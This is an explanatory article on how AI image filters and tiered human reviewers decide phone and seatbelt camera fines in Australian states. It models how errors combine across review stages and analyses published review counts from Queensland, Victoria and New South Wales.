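# AI-sorted images and staged human review in traffic and police enforcement

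## How images pass from software to a human decision

Some traffic and police authorities photograph everyone who passes a camera, use image-recognition software to discard most of the pictures, and have people judge the rest before anyone is fined or stopped. Several Australian states use such systems to find drivers holding phones and people travelling without a seatbelt, and some police forces use similar ones to find wanted people in crowds. The software stage, or AI filter, discards images it scores as unlikely to show an offence or a match and passes on the others. Each level of human decision after that is called a review tier.

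### The New South Wales trial

Until 2019, a driver in New South Wales was fined for using a phone only if a police officer saw it happen and pulled the car over. Police issued about 37,500 such fines in 2018, according to *Inquiry into Road Transport Amendment (Mobile Phone Detection) Bill 2019* (2019), Transport for NSW's submission to a parliamentary committee. Parliament had opened the way to camera detection in May 2018. From January to June 2019, the state tested cameras at two fixed sites and on trailers moved between other sites. The cameras checked over 8.5 million vehicles and detected more than 100,000 drivers using phones illegally, about 1.2 per cent. Nobody received a fine during the trial.

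The full programme started in December 2019 with three months of warning letters, and fines began on 1 March 2020, according to Transport for NSW's *NSW Automated Enforcement Camera Programs* (2024). In 2022 about one driver in 585 received a fine, compared with one in 82 detected during the trial. The agency attributes the fall to better behaviour, which probably explains some of it. However, the two figures are not directly comparable because they measure different stages of the process: the trial figure counts drivers detected, and the 2022 figure counts drivers fined.

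### The route of one photograph

When a driver holding a flat, dark object passes one of these cameras, the image goes through the process that Transport for NSW set out in 2019.

An infra-red flash fires and several cameras take pictures. One camera photographs the vehicle on the road so that officials can identify it later. Another photographs from a shallow angle to show a phone held to the ear, and a third points steeply down towards the lap, where people text.

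The AI filter then analyses the pictures. Software of this kind typically scores each image on how strongly it resembles an offence, and whoever runs the system chooses the threshold for flagging. If the driver's picture scores below the threshold, the system permanently deletes it, usually within an hour, and no person sees it. If it scores at or above the threshold, it becomes a flagged image and goes to the first review tier.

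That tier consists of the camera supplier's own staff, who must pass a criminal history check and take specialist training. They see a cropped, enlarged picture of the driver, without the number plate, the passengers, or the time and place. The state's privacy regulator, the Information and Privacy Commission NSW, influenced these limits. It raised concerns about the role of contractors when it heard of the trial, and advised the agency to keep images for as short a time as possible and to crop or pixelate them. If the picture doesn't clearly show phone use, the reviewer confirms no offence and the system deletes the file, typically within 48 hours of capture.

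Reviewers know that software has already selected the image, so they may accept its output without checking it enough themselves. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and the risk recurs at every later stage of review.

If the reviewer confirms a likely offence, the file goes over a secure link to Roads and Maritime Services, then the state's roads agency, for further verification. An officer of Revenue NSW, the state's fines and revenue office, makes the final check. The agency described this check as independent verification, meaning the officer is to examine the evidence afresh rather than merely countersign the contractor's finding. The vehicle's identity matters only at this stage, because someone has to receive the penalty notice.

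The registered operator, the person in whose name the vehicle is registered, is liable unless they name another driver within 21 days or have another defence, such as the theft of the car. In 2019 the penalty was a $344 fine and five demerit points. The operator can view the photograph online and ask Revenue NSW to review the fine, both for free. If Revenue NSW upholds the fine, the operator can take the matter to court.

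Other states have kept this order but changed the number of tiers. Victoria has more, according to VAGO's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the state's Auditor-General. An employee of the contractor, Jenoptik, first checks each flagged image. A team leader then checks that the camera session was valid, for instance that the camera was in the right place. Two more employees independently verify the image, and if they disagree on the outcome, a team leader looks at it. Jenoptik sends Victoria Police the images that its staff think show an offence and those they remain unsure about. Only the police decide whether to issue a fine.

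In Queensland, a member of the supplier's staff checks the images the software selects, and a government adjudication team then reviews each one twice, according to the *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024) that the consultancy IIS Partners wrote for the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads. State law requires an authorised officer, an official with the legal power to decide, to adjudicate before a notice goes out. The Queensland Government's public description, *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, omits the supplier's check and describes images going straight from the software to the authorised officer. In South Australia, a human adjudicator verifies the detection before a trained police officer reviews it again, according to the South Australian Government's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

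### Two kinds of error

The AI filter and the human reviewers, including contractors, both make two kinds of error. Passing on an image that shows no offence, such as one of a driver holding a wallet, is a false positive. Jenoptik gave the Victorian auditors a picture of a wallet as an example of something a reviewer could mistake for a phone. Rejecting an image that does show an offence is a false negative, which could happen if glare on the windscreen hid half of the driver's phone.

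A false positive goes to human reviewers, who can reject it. If they all miss the error, the driver can still look at the photograph and object. A false negative at the filter is normally final, because no reviewer sees the image, the driver has no reason to complain, and the image is gone within hours. Adding reviewers after the filter can therefore remove false positives but cannot recover an offence that the filter rejected.

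Victorian regulations require deletion within 24 hours if the AI filter rejects an image and within 30 days if a person rejects it later, but they allow up to six months if the department or its contractor needs the image for monitoring. The department pulls images from the cameras to test the filter's accuracy, and VAGO found that in 2025 it had kept some of them for longer than the law allows. In 2024, Queensland's adjudication team stored every image it received, including those it judged to show no offence, partly to help investigate drivers who falsely name someone else. The Queensland assessment advised deletion by default. Deleting images quickly protects the people in them but also destroys the evidence needed to find out what the filter misses.

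A hypothetical example illustrates the terms that describe how a stage performs. Suppose 10,000 drivers pass a camera and 100 of them are holding phones. The prevalence, the share of images reaching a stage that truly show an offence, is 1 per cent. If the filter flags 300 images, its pass rate, the share it sends on, is 3 per cent. If 90 of those 300 show phones, the filter's precision, the share of passed images that are true offences, is 30 per cent. The other 210 flagged images are false positives, and the 10 phone images the filter missed are false negatives.

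Of the 300 images that reach the contractor, 90 show phones. The precision of each stage is the prevalence at the next, so prevalence at the first review tier is 30 per cent, thirty times what it was at the roadside.

The fourth term is wrongful notice, a fine or notice sent to someone who did not commit the offence, whatever the cause. It covers more than false positives that survive every tier. If someone holds a phone while driving a borrowed car, the notice goes first to the owner, even if every reviewer judged the picture correctly.

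### What the agency said human review was for

In 2019, Transport for NSW tasked human reviewers with discarding images without clear evidence and helping to improve the software. The agency said the process also strengthened security and privacy. The most important reason for human review was that, under the bill before Parliament, an object in a driver's hand in one of these photographs would be presumed to be a phone unless the driver could show otherwise on the balance of probabilities. The agency argued that adjudication and verification, alongside the courts, provided "practical checks and balances" on that presumption.

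Ian Faulks, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, considered the presumption a problem. He told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that a chocolate bar or a wallet might look like a phone, and that police at the roadside had to provide evidence that the object was a phone.

His point limits what review could achieve here. An officer who stops a car can inspect the object, but a reviewer has only the photograph, which the agency says shows an object with "the form of a mobile phone". Reviewers can reject a blurred picture or an obvious wallet, but they cannot determine what a phone-shaped object was if the picture does not show it. The presumption was meant to cover those cases. The agency replied that the driver is best placed to know what the object was.

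### Three ways to divide the work

In all these programmes, software sorts the images and humans decide only on those it flags. The software can therefore clear a driver without human review, but it cannot issue a fine without it. Police face recognition follows the same pattern. Software compares each passing face with a watchlist, discards those that score below the threshold and alerts an officer to the rest. The officer then has minutes, or only seconds, to decide whether to stop the person.

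Without software to sort the images, people would have to look at every vehicle. Transport for NSW wants to check each registered vehicle at least 20 times a year on average, and the state now has 7.5 million of them, its secretary Josh Murray said in Young Witness' *Mobile phone and seatbelt detection camera program expanded*. That is at least 150 million checks a year, or roughly 411,000 a day. If a reviewer spent five seconds on each vehicle, the checks would take about 570 hours a day, or some 95 people working six-hour shifts every day of the year. The five seconds is an assumption and may be too low, since there are several pictures of each car, and the estimate doesn't include a second review.

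A rich state could pay people to review every image, but they would spend nearly all their time looking at people who have done nothing wrong. Murray put the 2025 rates at about one phone offence in every 1,200 vehicles and one seatbelt offence in just under 1,300. At five seconds a vehicle, a reviewer would find an offence about every 50 minutes. Strangers would also see into every passing car, which the rapid deletion of rejected images is meant to prevent. In Queensland, the filter cut the number of cases needing human review by 98 per cent, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*.

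In the remaining option, the software decides alone, and a score above the threshold leads directly to a fine. WhichCar, a motoring site, reported in 2026 that Transport for NSW had proposed this for its phone and seatbelt cameras, but the proposal had not yet gone before the state government. Critics compared it to Robodebt, a federal scheme of automated debt notices that the Federal Court later found unlawful. Information Age had made the same comparison when the cameras launched in 2019, but at that time the human check was the reason to hope they would fare better.

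## How the software's threshold sets errors and workload

With a low threshold, the AI filter misses fewer offences but sends reviewers many more pictures of people who did nothing wrong. Operators can change the threshold later, as British police have done with face recognition. The effect on workload is easy to predict, but the effect on wrongful notices also depends on how well reviewers handle the pictures they receive.

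### How errors combine across stages

Two rates describe how well a stage works, whether software or a person makes the decision. The detection rate, t, is the share of true offences that the stage passes on. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of all other images that it passes on. If N images reach the stage and p is the prevalence, then:

flagged images = N × [p × t + (1 − p) × f]

precision = (p × t) / [p × t + (1 − p) × f]

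In both formulas, p × t represents the offences the stage catches and (1 − p) × f represents its false positives.

An image leads to a fine only if every stage passes it on, so the rates multiply. For an AI filter followed by two review tiers:

combined detection rate = t₁ × t₂ × t₃

combined false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂ × f₃

The filter's rates are t₁ and f₁, and each reviewer's rates apply to the images that reach that reviewer. No rate can exceed 1, so an extra stage cannot raise either product and will usually lower both. Fewer innocent people then receive fines, but more offenders escape, because any one reviewer can reject a genuine offence. If three stages each catch 90 per cent of the offences that reach them, together they catch 73 per cent.

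The whole pipeline cannot detect a larger share of offences than the filter does, so if the filter misses 10 per cent, the pipeline misses at least 10 per cent.

Dividing the false positives by the true offences gives a quick way to predict the mix of notices:

wrongful notices per correct notice = (1 − p)/p × f₁/t₁ × f₂/t₂ × f₃/t₃

This counts only the wrongful notices that come from misreading a picture, not those with other causes, such as a borrowed car.

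### A worked example with one million images

Suppose a camera network takes 1,000,000 images, of which 10,000 (1 per cent) show offences and 990,000 do not. That rate is close to the 1.2 per cent that the New South Wales trial detected. The remaining figures are hypothetical.

A strict filter catches 90 per cent of the offences and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other images, so it flags 9,000 offences and 9,900 false positives, or 18,900 images in total. A loose filter, which could be the same software with a lower threshold, catches 98 per cent of the offences and wrongly flags 14 per cent of the other images, so it flags 9,800 offences and 138,600 false positives, or 148,400 images in total.

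The flagged images go to a reviewer who confirms 90 per cent of true offences and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the rest. The table also shows the result of adding a second reviewer who has the same rates and whose errors are independent of the first reviewer's.

| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged images | 18,900 | 148,400 |
| Precision of the filter | 48% | 6.6% |
| Correct notices after one reviewer | 8,100 | 8,820 |
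| Wrongful notices after one reviewer | 198 | 2,772 |
| Wrongful share after one reviewer | 2.4% | 24% |
| Correct notices after two reviewers | 7,290 | 7,938 |
| Wrongful notices after two reviewers | about 4 | about 55 |
| Wrongful share after two reviewers | about 0.05% | about 0.7% |

With one reviewer, the loose filter leads to 720 more correct notices and 2,574 more wrongful ones, or about 3.6 extra wrongful notices for each extra offender caught. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases but sees 14 times as many false positives after the loose filter. Sending more images to humans is therefore not automatically safer, because it gives them more innocent people to mistake for offenders as well as more offences to find.

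A second reviewer removes 98 per cent of the remaining wrongful notices, but only if the two reviewers' errors are independent. If both misread the same wallet in a picture, the second check adds nothing. The second reviewer also rejects hundreds of real offences. As a result, the loose filter with two reviewers catches slightly fewer offenders than the strict filter with one, 7,938 against 8,100. It also needs more than eight times as many reviews, but it leads to 55 wrongful notices rather than 198.

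The share of notices that are wrongful also rises when drivers commit fewer offences and nothing else changes. At the 2025 New South Wales rate of about one phone offence in 1,200 vehicles, the strict filter and one reviewer with the same error rates would produce 23 per cent wrongful notices instead of 2.4 per cent, because there would be a twelfth as many offences but almost the same number of false positives. This is not an estimate for New South Wales, whose filter and reviewers may be far more accurate.

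### If the reviewer's error rate changes

In the example, the reviewer has the same 2 per cent error rate after both filters, which is probably unrealistic. The extra images that a loose filter flags have lower scores, so many of them may be easy to reject, such as pictures of drivers with both hands visibly empty. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed only 0.2 per cent of the extra images, the wrongful share after the loose filter would fall from 24 per cent to 4.9 per cent, still twice the strict filter's share. To match the strict filter, the reviewer could wrongly confirm only about one in 7,300 of the extra images.

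A heavier workload could also make reviewers less accurate. If they confirmed 5 per cent of all false positives, 5.8 per cent of confirmed cases would be wrongful after the strict filter and 44 per cent after the loose one.

Reviewers may come to trust the strict filter and confirm too readily, because nearly half the images it flags are real offences. But they would have to confirm about 26 per cent of its false positives before the wrongful share was as large as it is under the loose filter with reviewers who confirm 2 per cent.

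Review can make decisions worse overall. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied software that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon on a given day. The software alone was right on 92.7 per cent of days. The researchers passed 44 per cent of the days to a simulated reviewer. A reviewer who was right 90 per cent of the time reduced overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent, while one who was right 95 per cent of the time raised it to 93.6 per cent. To improve overall accuracy, the reviewer had to be right more than 93.05 per cent of the time, which was the software's own accuracy on those days. The simulated reviewer was equally likely to err on easy and hard days, which is probably not true of real people.

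### Choosing a threshold from costs

To choose a threshold, an authority has to decide how bad each kind of error is and what review costs. Let M be the cost of missing an offence, W the cost of a wrongful notice and R the cost of one review. Suppose an image has probability q of showing an offence. Discarding it costs q × M on average. Sending it to a reviewer costs R, plus the average cost of the reviewer's own mistakes, which is (1 − t) × q × M for missed offences and f × (1 − q) × W for wrongful notices. Review is the cheaper option when:

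q > (R + f × W) / (t × M + f × W)

For example, suppose a review has a weight of 1, a missed offence 50 and a wrongful notice 500. If the reviewer never made mistakes, any image with more than a 2 per cent chance of showing an offence would be worth reviewing. With the reviewer from the worked example, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. Less reliable reviewers should therefore get fewer images, even when the software is unsure. Adding the second independent reviewer lowers the threshold to about 3 per cent, even when the extra reviews are counted.

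At these prices the loose filter is a poor choice. If it flags everything the strict filter does, only 800 of the other 129,500 images it flags show an offence, or 0.6 per cent. On average, those extra images are not worth reviewing, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

An authority can compare the two filters without assigning a value to every outcome. With one reviewer, the loose filter is better only if missing an offence is worse than 180 extra reviews (15 minutes of work at five seconds each) and 3.6 wrongful notices together. Some authorities might accept that trade for a very dangerous offence, but it is hard to justify for a seatbelt offence.

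The right threshold can also depend on what the software predicts. In an example with assumed values, Yu and colleagues treat missing a dangerously warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do one review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. With a perfect reviewer, a day that the software calls safe should then go to review if the chance of error is above 1 per cent, and a day that it calls dangerous only if that chance is above 33.3 per cent. An authority that considers a wrongful fine worse than a missed offence would instead want more checking when the software reports an offence than when it reports none.

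All these calculations need a probability, and a filter's score may not be one. The rule works only if about one in five images scored 0.2 really shows an offence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a cost-based threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. In a camera programme, that could mean one threshold for phones and another for seatbelts.

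### One threshold or two

The Australian camera systems use one threshold. With a second, higher threshold, they would discard low-scoring images, send the middle group to human reviewers and confirm the highest-scoring images automatically.

With the same costs as before, automatic confirmation becomes cheaper than one review when the probability of an offence exceeds about 98.8 per cent. The system would therefore discard images below 20 per cent, send those between 20 and 98.8 per cent to a reviewer, and issue fines for the rest without a human check. Most of the saving above the upper threshold comes from avoiding the reviewer's mistakes, since this reviewer rejects one real offence in ten. If the reviewer never missed an offence, the upper threshold would be about 99.8 per cent.

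Such high thresholds are difficult to verify. If staff checked 1,000 randomly chosen images from the top group and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which is more than the 0.2 per cent allowed in the second case.

Banks and payment firms already control fraud by approving a transaction, blocking it or sending it to an analyst. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) argues that a high or low score from the software isn't enough to justify skipping the analyst. Under Deng's method, staff audit a random sample of transactions, including ones the software would handle alone. The firm automates decisions for a range of scores only if recent audits show that the error rate in that range is low enough.

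Deng tested this on three sets of financial data with simulated audits, assuming that the risk of fraud had not changed since the audits. The software could handle 84.4, 67.4 and 81.3 per cent of cases, but staff still had to review 24.1, 46.0 and 43.1 per cent. The figures for each dataset add up to more than 100 per cent because staff audited some of the automated cases. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many used up the time automation was meant to save. A traffic authority that confirmed some fines automatically would face the same trade-off. In Queensland it would also need a change in the law on authorised officers.

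### Chow's rule, selective classification and learning to defer

The theory behind these choices goes back to 1970, when C. K. Chow published a rule for when a pattern-recognition system should use the reject option, which means declining to answer. The rule compares the expected cost of an error with a fixed cost of declining, c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the version for two possible answers. If an error costs 1, the system should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answer "no" when it is below c, and decline in between. If c is 0.2, the system declines whenever the probability is between 20 and 80 per cent.

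The cost formulas for traffic cameras give exactly this rule if the reviewer is perfect and both kinds of error cost 1. A camera filter with one threshold uses only the lower limit, because it can reject images on its own but must send every possible "yes" to a person.

*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that Chow's results imply the first cases a machine declines to decide reduce errors the most, and later ones help less and less. The two filters in the worked example follow this pattern, with 9,000 offences in the first 18,900 flagged images and only 800 in the next 129,500.

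Selective classification, a later approach, doesn't require the developer to set a penalty for declining to decide a case. It compares coverage, the share of cases the software decides alone, with the error rate on those cases. A developer can hold one constant and try to improve the other. The strict filter decides 98 per cent of images alone and is wrong on only 0.1 per cent of those, but it misses a tenth of all offences. Because only 1 per cent of the images show offences, even a filter that discarded every image would be right 99 per cent of the time. The 98 per cent cut in human review in Queensland also measures coverage, not how many offences the filter discarded.

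Unlike Chow's rule and selective classification, which depend only on how likely the software is to be wrong, learning to defer also depends on how likely the person is to be wrong. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a method in which developers start with cases for which they have both the correct answers and an expert's decisions. They train one part of the software to answer and another to choose whether the software or the expert should decide. The aim is to reduce the combined errors of the software and the expert, so a case that is hard for the software may still stay with it if the expert would probably do worse.

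For traffic cameras, this would mean training the filter to account for the kinds of images that reviewers often get wrong. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 30 per cent of pictures of drivers holding wallets. With the costs used earlier, the filter should send them an image that could show a wallet only if the probability that it shows a phone exceeds about 77 per cent, rather than 20 per cent. The filter would then discard more images of wallets, but also more images of phones that look like wallets. To train it, the authority would need to know what drivers were actually holding in many past images, and the photographs alone may not show this.

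More elaborate methods do not always work better. In the river study, Yu and colleagues compared the average daily cost of several methods, counting one review as 1. The cost was 0.416 for Chow's rule and 0.567 for a model that predicted the software's errors from six kinds of signal, although that model was slightly better at ranking risky days. Two simplified versions of learning to defer had costs of 1.048 and 1.310. Chow's rule did well here partly because the software's probabilities were already reliable.

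### When reviewers are scarce

Any of these rules can lead to more reviews than the staff can do. New South Wales wants roughly 411,000 checks a day. At the rates from the worked example and five seconds a review, the strict filter would create about 11 hours of first-tier work a day, and the loose filter about 85 hours. Working six-hour shifts, that would take two people with the strict filter and fifteen with the loose one. If the authority could hire only two, with the loose filter it would have to raise the threshold or let the queue grow.

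Limited review time is best used on the cases where people improve most on the software, which are not always the ones where the software is least certain. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that the best rule gives each decision-maker a penalty, called a "shadow price", that rises as their time becomes scarcer. The rule subtracts this penalty from the decision-maker's expected accuracy on a case, then gives the case to whoever has the highest result. A decision-maker with scarcer time must therefore improve more on the alternative to get the case.

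The researchers tested a method that learns, as it goes along, how to use the amount of noise in a photograph to choose who should classify it. They used recorded answers from one person and a neural network that had both classified noisy photographs. One was right 77 per cent of the time and the other 86 per cent. The test repeated 200 photographs ten times each to make 2,000 tasks, which were run in 100 random orders. The researchers tried five ways of dividing the work, giving one decision-maker between 20 and 80 per cent of it. The method's error rate was 1.26 to 4.21 percentage points lower than that of random assignment with the same division of work.

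The method did improve on random assignment, but only modestly, and random assignment is easy to beat. It also received the correct answer after every task, whereas a traffic authority usually learns the answer late, if at all. The authority learns nothing about discarded images unless it checks a sample.

People may also become less accurate as they work through a queue. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated experts who improve briefly as they warm up and then tire. In one set of tests, the experts' accuracy peaked at 80 to 100 per cent and could eventually fall to 40 or 50 per cent. The researchers trained software to take account of how many cases the expert had already judged. On four image datasets, the software was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance, whatever share of the work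 went to the expert. The gain in a real programme would depend on whether its reviewers tire in a similar way.

A threshold can also vary with the length of the review queue. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) reports that companies moderating online content typically use fixed thresholds to choose posts for human review. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a language model answers questions and passes some of them to experts. They proved that the best policy sends a question to an expert only if the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the burden of the review, including the delay to other questions. The best threshold therefore changes with the length of the queue. Their proof assumes that the experts are always right, so it leaves out cases where reviewers wrongly confirm the software's results, which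 make the loose filter harmful in the worked example.

A threshold that moves with the queue also raises a fairness problem for fines. A driver photographed on a busy day would be less likely to be fined than one photographed doing the same thing on a quiet day.

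## What the published counts show at each stage of review

The error rates in the worked example were hypothetical, but the state auditors of Queensland and Victoria have published real counts of how many images reached each stage of review and how many fines followed. These counts show where images are removed and who rejects them, though it is much harder to work out from them how often the software or the reviewers were right.

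### Queensland

In 2024 Queensland had nine portable camera devices and monitored 12 traffic lanes with fixed cameras, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). Radar triggers each camera, which takes several pictures of every passing vehicle, including its number plate and front seats. The AI filter runs inside the camera, so the images it rejects never leave the roadside.

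As in New South Wales, the contractor's staff see only a cropped picture. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022) explains that the AI filter crops the picture, zooming in so that nobody can identify the vehicle. The camera sends the cropped picture over an encrypted link to the contractor, where a reviewer checks whether it is clear enough and seems to show an offence.

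Images that pass this check go to the Queensland Revenue Office, the part of the state treasury that administers fines. Its officers can see the number plate, and their system fills in details from the vehicle register. They can also look up whether someone has a seatbelt exemption, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' 2024 assessment.

Two officers review every case. The adjudicator decides whether it is an offence, and a quality assurance officer then checks that decision. The second officer probably knows what the first decided, and they may have discussed it. Staff told consultants who visited the team for the 2022 assessment that talking to each other about images was vital to their work. The department had split the team between two floors, so staff had started sharing pictures online to get a colleague's opinion. They stopped when they learned of the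 privacy risk.

In 2024, the AI filter made 208.4 million assessments and flagged 2.7 million of them for the contractor. The contractor passed 137,000 potential offences to the Revenue Office, which issued 114,000 fines. On an average day, the contractor reviewed about 7,400 flagged assessments and the Revenue Office about 370. At five seconds per review, as assumed earlier, the contractor's reviews would take about ten hours a day.

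The Queensland Audit Office saw an advantage in the contractor's high workload, because it means people check more of the software's assessments while the software's accuracy is still improving. The reviewers' yes-or-no answers also help to train the software, which makes good use of the rejected images but could teach it the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers regularly rejected pictures of phones half hidden by a sleeve, for instance, the software could learn to discard such pictures before anyone saw them.

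### Victoria

Victoria's cameras sit on trailers that the contractor, Jenoptik, moves between sites according to a monthly police roster. A session is the time a camera spends operating at one site. The filter deletes images that it scores as showing no offence, and a Jenoptik employee makes an initial check of the rest.

The session check is useful because Jenoptik can replace an unsuitable site, such as one with roadworks, before the police approve the change. If the camera was in the wrong place, Jenoptik rejects the image even if the driver is clearly holding a phone.

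The two verifiers must each decide separately, whereas Queensland's quality assurance officer checks a colleague's decision. A subcontractor does part of Jenoptik's verification.

The police staff who make the final decision also handle fines from the state's other road safety cameras and follow the same procedures for both. They can ask a supervisor about images they are unsure about. VAGO argues that the police have an incentive to be accurate because they bear the cost and risk of a court case if a driver contests the fine. That is plausible, but the incentive is probably weak if few drivers go to court.

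In a normal case, four people look at the picture before a notice goes out (the initial reviewer, the two verifiers and a police decision-maker), and a fifth checks the session.

Jenoptik's staff can reject what they call a low-confidence image, such as one in which the driver is holding something that may or may not be a phone. VAGO considers this a safeguard against wrongly alleging an offence. Jenoptik sends other doubtful images to the police when the two verifiers are unsure, or when they disagree and the team leader who settles the disagreement is unsure. Jenoptik uses the police decisions on these images to improve its own procedures, and meets with the police to look for trends.

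VAGO does not explain when staff should reject a doubtful image and when they should refer it. If Jenoptik referred more doubtful images, its pass rate would rise and the police would probably confirm a smaller share of referrals, even if the reviewers' skill had not changed.

From July 2023 to September 2025, the cameras photographed 31,437,979 vehicles, and the police issued 188,493 infringements, about 55 per cent of them for seatbelt offences. For every 1,000 vehicles, the AI filter passed 147 images to human review, Jenoptik sent 7 potential offences to the police, and the police issued 6 infringements.

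The Victorian filter therefore passes on almost the same share of images as the loose filter in the worked example, which flagged 14.8 per cent. Suppose that 140 of the 147 images showed no offence and that the initial reviewer wrongly accepted 2 per cent of those, the rate assumed in that example. Nearly three false positives per 1,000 vehicles would then move to the next tier, where the later checks would have to catch them. That is nearly half the number of infringements the police finally issue, which is six per 1,000 vehicles.

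### Comparing the two states

The table compares the counts. The final authority is the Revenue Office in Queensland and the police in Victoria. The percentages, the fines per 1,000 and the Victorian counts marked "about" are calculated from the auditors' figures.

| | Queensland, 2024 | Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted at the AI filter | Assessments | Vehicles |
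| Number at the AI filter | 208.4 million | 31,437,979 |
| Reviewed by the contractor | 2.7 million | about 4.6 million |
| Reviewed by the final authority | 137,000 | about 220,000 |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 188,493 |
| Pass rate of the AI filter | 1.3% | 14.7% |
| Pass rate of the contractor | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Pass rate of the final authority | 83% | 86% |
| Fines per 1,000 units counted | 0.55 | 6.0 |

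The human stages look very similar, with both contractors passing on about one case in 20 and both final authorities confirming roughly five in six. The Victorian percentages are approximate because VAGO rounded its figures per 1,000 vehicles. The 7 cases sent to the police could be anything from 6.5 to 7.5, so the police could have confirmed between 80 and 92 per cent of them.

In both states, the contractors' staff made about 99 per cent of all human rejections. In Queensland they rejected nearly 2.6 million flagged assessments, while the Revenue Office rejected 23,000 cases. The Queensland Government's public description of the process omits the contractor's check, where almost all human rejections occur.

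Part of the large apparent difference between the Queensland and Victorian filters comes from what each state counts. Victoria counts each vehicle once, while Queensland counts assessments, and its software can assess one photo of a vehicle for both a phone offence and a seatbelt offence. This would explain the whole gap only if Queensland made about eleven assessments per vehicle. The Queensland Audit Office does not give the actual number.

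Three assessments per vehicle is a reasonable guess, because the cameras detect three offences: a driver with a phone, a driver without a proper seatbelt and a front passenger without one. If that guess is right, Queensland's filter would flag at most 3.9 per cent of vehicles, and the state would issue about 1.6 fines per 1,000 vehicles. The 2025 rates given by Transport for NSW's secretary add up to a similar figure for New South Wales, about 1.6 phone and seatbelt offences per 1,000 vehicles. Victoria's figures would still be almost four times as high as Queensland's, both for vehicles flagged and for fines.

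A lower threshold in the Victorian filter, though possible, would not by itself produce this pattern. Lowering a threshold mostly adds images that show no offence, so the contractor should then pass on a smaller share of the images it reviews. But Jenoptik passes on almost the same share as Queensland's contractor. Victoria's cameras may therefore record more offences per vehicle, perhaps because of where the trailers stand or how strictly reviewers apply the rules.

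Several other details make the comparison less exact:

- Victoria's flagged total counts images, although VAGO gives it per 1,000 vehicles. If the filter sometimes flags more than one image of a vehicle, it flags less than 14.7 per cent of vehicles.
- Victoria's figures are averages over 27 months in which behaviour seems to have changed. According to a state government website that VAGO cites, 0.69 per cent of road users broke the phone and seatbelt laws in July to September 2023, and 0.47 per cent did so in the same months of 2025.
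- The Victorian department could not be certain which version of the AI software the cameras used from March 2024. It approved a new version in December 2025, after the period of these counts, so the current filter may have a different pass rate.
- Queensland's 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew. The 83 per cent therefore measures how often officers issued a fine, and the share of cases that led to a lasting fine is lower.

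### New South Wales and South Australia

The figures for New South Wales are less complete and harder to interpret. Collis (2026), in the news.com.au article *AI road cameras rake in $100m as drivers fight fines*, gives 85,328 potential seatbelt offences and 72,104 fines for the first year of seatbelt enforcement by camera. The number of fines is equal to 84.5 per cent of the potential offences. The state has not released equivalent figures for phones.

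Collis attributes the numbers to parliamentary data, without naming the document, and describes the 85,328 as cases "flagged by the AI system". If that is right, the New South Wales filter is far more precise than those in Queensland and Victoria, because more than five in six of the images it flags lead to a fine, compared with about one in 24 in the other two states. The 85,328 cases had more likely already passed the contractor's check and were waiting for a final decision. The 84.5 per cent pass rate would then fall between those of the final authorities in Queensland and Victoria. This is an inference from the other two states, and the parliamentary data may define the figure differently.

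The total of 72,104 fines is also doubtful. Seatbelt enforcement by camera started on 1 July 2024, the first day of the 2024–25 financial year. The same article says the state issued more than 126,000 camera-detected seatbelt fines in that financial year, so 72,104 cannot be the total for the same twelve months.

The 72,104 figure may cover less than a year. The NSW Government's *Seatbelt cameras reveal alarming rate of offences* reports more than 11,400 penalties in the first 21 days, or about 540 a day. At that pace, the state would have reached 72,104 in about four and a half months. The pass rate could still be correct if both numbers used to calculate it cover the same period, but neither is reliable as an annual total.

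About three-quarters of those early penalties were for wearing a seatbelt incorrectly. Reviewers must judge whether the strap's position breaks the rules, which can be harder than seeing whether the person is wearing a belt at all. The share of cases they reject may therefore depend partly on how strictly they read the rules, and a pass rate for seatbelt cases may not apply to phone cases.

South Australia's cameras enforce only the phone rules. The state has two stages of review, first by an adjudicator and then by a police officer. The South Australian Government says the officer has video as well as still images. The video could help when a single frame is ambiguous.

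The government's public explanation gives no counts for either tier, so a comparison with other states is impossible. It also gives no error rates. Its case for accuracy rests on the vendor's duty to prove that the equipment is accredited, consistent results in other states and the human checks.

### Why a pass rate is not an accuracy rate

The Queensland Audit Office's four counts are useful for understanding the programme's workload but are a poor measure of its accuracy, although the Audit Office presented them as accuracy statistics. A pass rate includes every case that a stage sends on, whether or not the decision was right. For example, an officer who rejected every sixth case without opening the picture would have the same pass rate as the Revenue Office.

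The counts from Queensland's final stage don't show how accurately the officers judge cases. They would issue 114,000 fines if 114,000 of the 137,000 cases were real offences and they judged every case correctly. They would issue the same number if 120,000 were real offences, but they rejected 11,000 of those and wrongly confirmed 5,000 of the 17,000 cases that showed no offence. In the second scenario, 5,000 people would be wrongly fined and 11,000 offences would go unpunished.

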